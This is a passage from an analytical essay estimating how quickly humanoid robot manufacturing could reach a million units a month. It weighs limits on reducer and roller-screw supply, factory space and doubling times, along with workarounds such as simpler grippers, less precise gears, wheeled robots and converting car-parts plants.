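These figures assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. If current users keep their supply, each multiple in the last column rises by one. Monthly demand for screws depends on the robot's design, since each screw in the design adds a million. A design with a dozen straight-line joints would require 12 million screws a month.

If reducer output doubled by mid-2028, as Epoch's baseline roughly implies, it would have to grow another 12-fold in six months, or double every seven weeks. No industrial expansion described so far approached that rate at such a scale. Stockpiles could help at the start, but building the first month's million robots from stock would require more than a year of current world reducer output to have been saved.

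Assembly seems easier. Epoch estimates that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that density, 12 million robots a year would need about 133 million square feet, or 44 plants the size of a 3-million-square-foot Ford factory in Louisville. Ford converted that plant to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. American factories make only about 10 million vehicles a year, so the zones would need roughly the whole industry's assembly space. But robots are much smaller than cars, so a well-planned factory could probably make many more per square foot.

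Another way to judge the schedule is to count doublings from present robot output:

number of doublings = log₂ (target / starting output)

| Starting output of humanoids | Doublings to 12 million a year | If each takes 6 months | If each takes 10 to 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 a year (2025) | 9.6 | 4.8 years | 8 to 13 years |
| 64,000 a year (2026, if the trend continues) | 7.6 | 3.8 years | 6 to 10 years |
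| 200,000 a year (Epoch's assumption for the end of 2027) | 5.9 | 3 years | 5 to 8 years |

This method probably overstates how long the task would take. If the parts were available, a firm that builds 100 robots a month could open a plant that builds 10,000 a month without going through each doubling in between. Epoch's longer doubling times also come from products already made in large numbers. Counting from present reducer output is more informative. Growth of 24-fold is 4.6 doublings, which take four to six years at 10 to 16 months each.

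### Ways around the hardest parts

If designers departed from Epoch's parts list and could use any type of reducer in any joint, the world's 17 million reducers a year would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids at 22 each, instead of 500,000. That gain is useful but small compared with the 24-fold growth needed. Simpler hands would save more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers copied it, demand for reducers could triple. Grippers need only a few actuators, and software has sometimes made up for the limits of simple grippers.

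Many more factories could make gears for robots if the gears could be less precise. On an arm that reaches 70 centimeters, a gear reducer with one arcminute of play (a sixtieth of a degree) lets the hand move by 0.2 millimeters, and one with ten arcminutes lets it move by 2 millimeters. Two millimeters hardly matters for lifting boxes but does for fitting a bearing, though a camera and quick corrections might bring the hand to the right place. AI engineers might redesign a whole robot around less precise gears in days, but they would still have to run prototypes for months to learn how fast the joints wear.

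The scenario's million robots also need not be humanoids. Makers already produce about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Each group exceeds a million a month, but these robots can't wire a switchboard or run a lathe. Fixed arms fall between them and humanoids, and need roughly a quarter of a humanoid's parts. In a factory with level floors, an arm next to a machine can load it all day without legs. Putting a humanoid's upper body on wheels also removes the need for the planetary reducers in its thighs, which are among the scarcest parts.

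Converting car-parts plants looks more promising than converting car assembly lines, because transmission factories already cut, harden and grind gears in large numbers. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, particularly car factories. He compares the amount of material passing through the factories, which is a poor guide for precision parts. The grinders in a transmission plant might make planetary gears after some new tooling and weeks of trials, but they would be less useful for thin flexible cups or the inside threads of a roller screw.

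If combining these methods cut the number of scarce reducers in each robot to a quarter, making 12 million robots a year would require six times the present reducer output instead of 24 times. If output doubled by mid-2028, it would still have to triple, which would take 16 to 25 months at Epoch's growth rates. Makers would then reach a million simple robots a month between late 2029 and the summer of 2030, if enough factories were ready and nothing else ran short. Better planning and AI instruction might bring that forward. Most of the robots would be arms and wheeled machines suited to loading lathes and moving parts, and people would still do much of the work on building sites.
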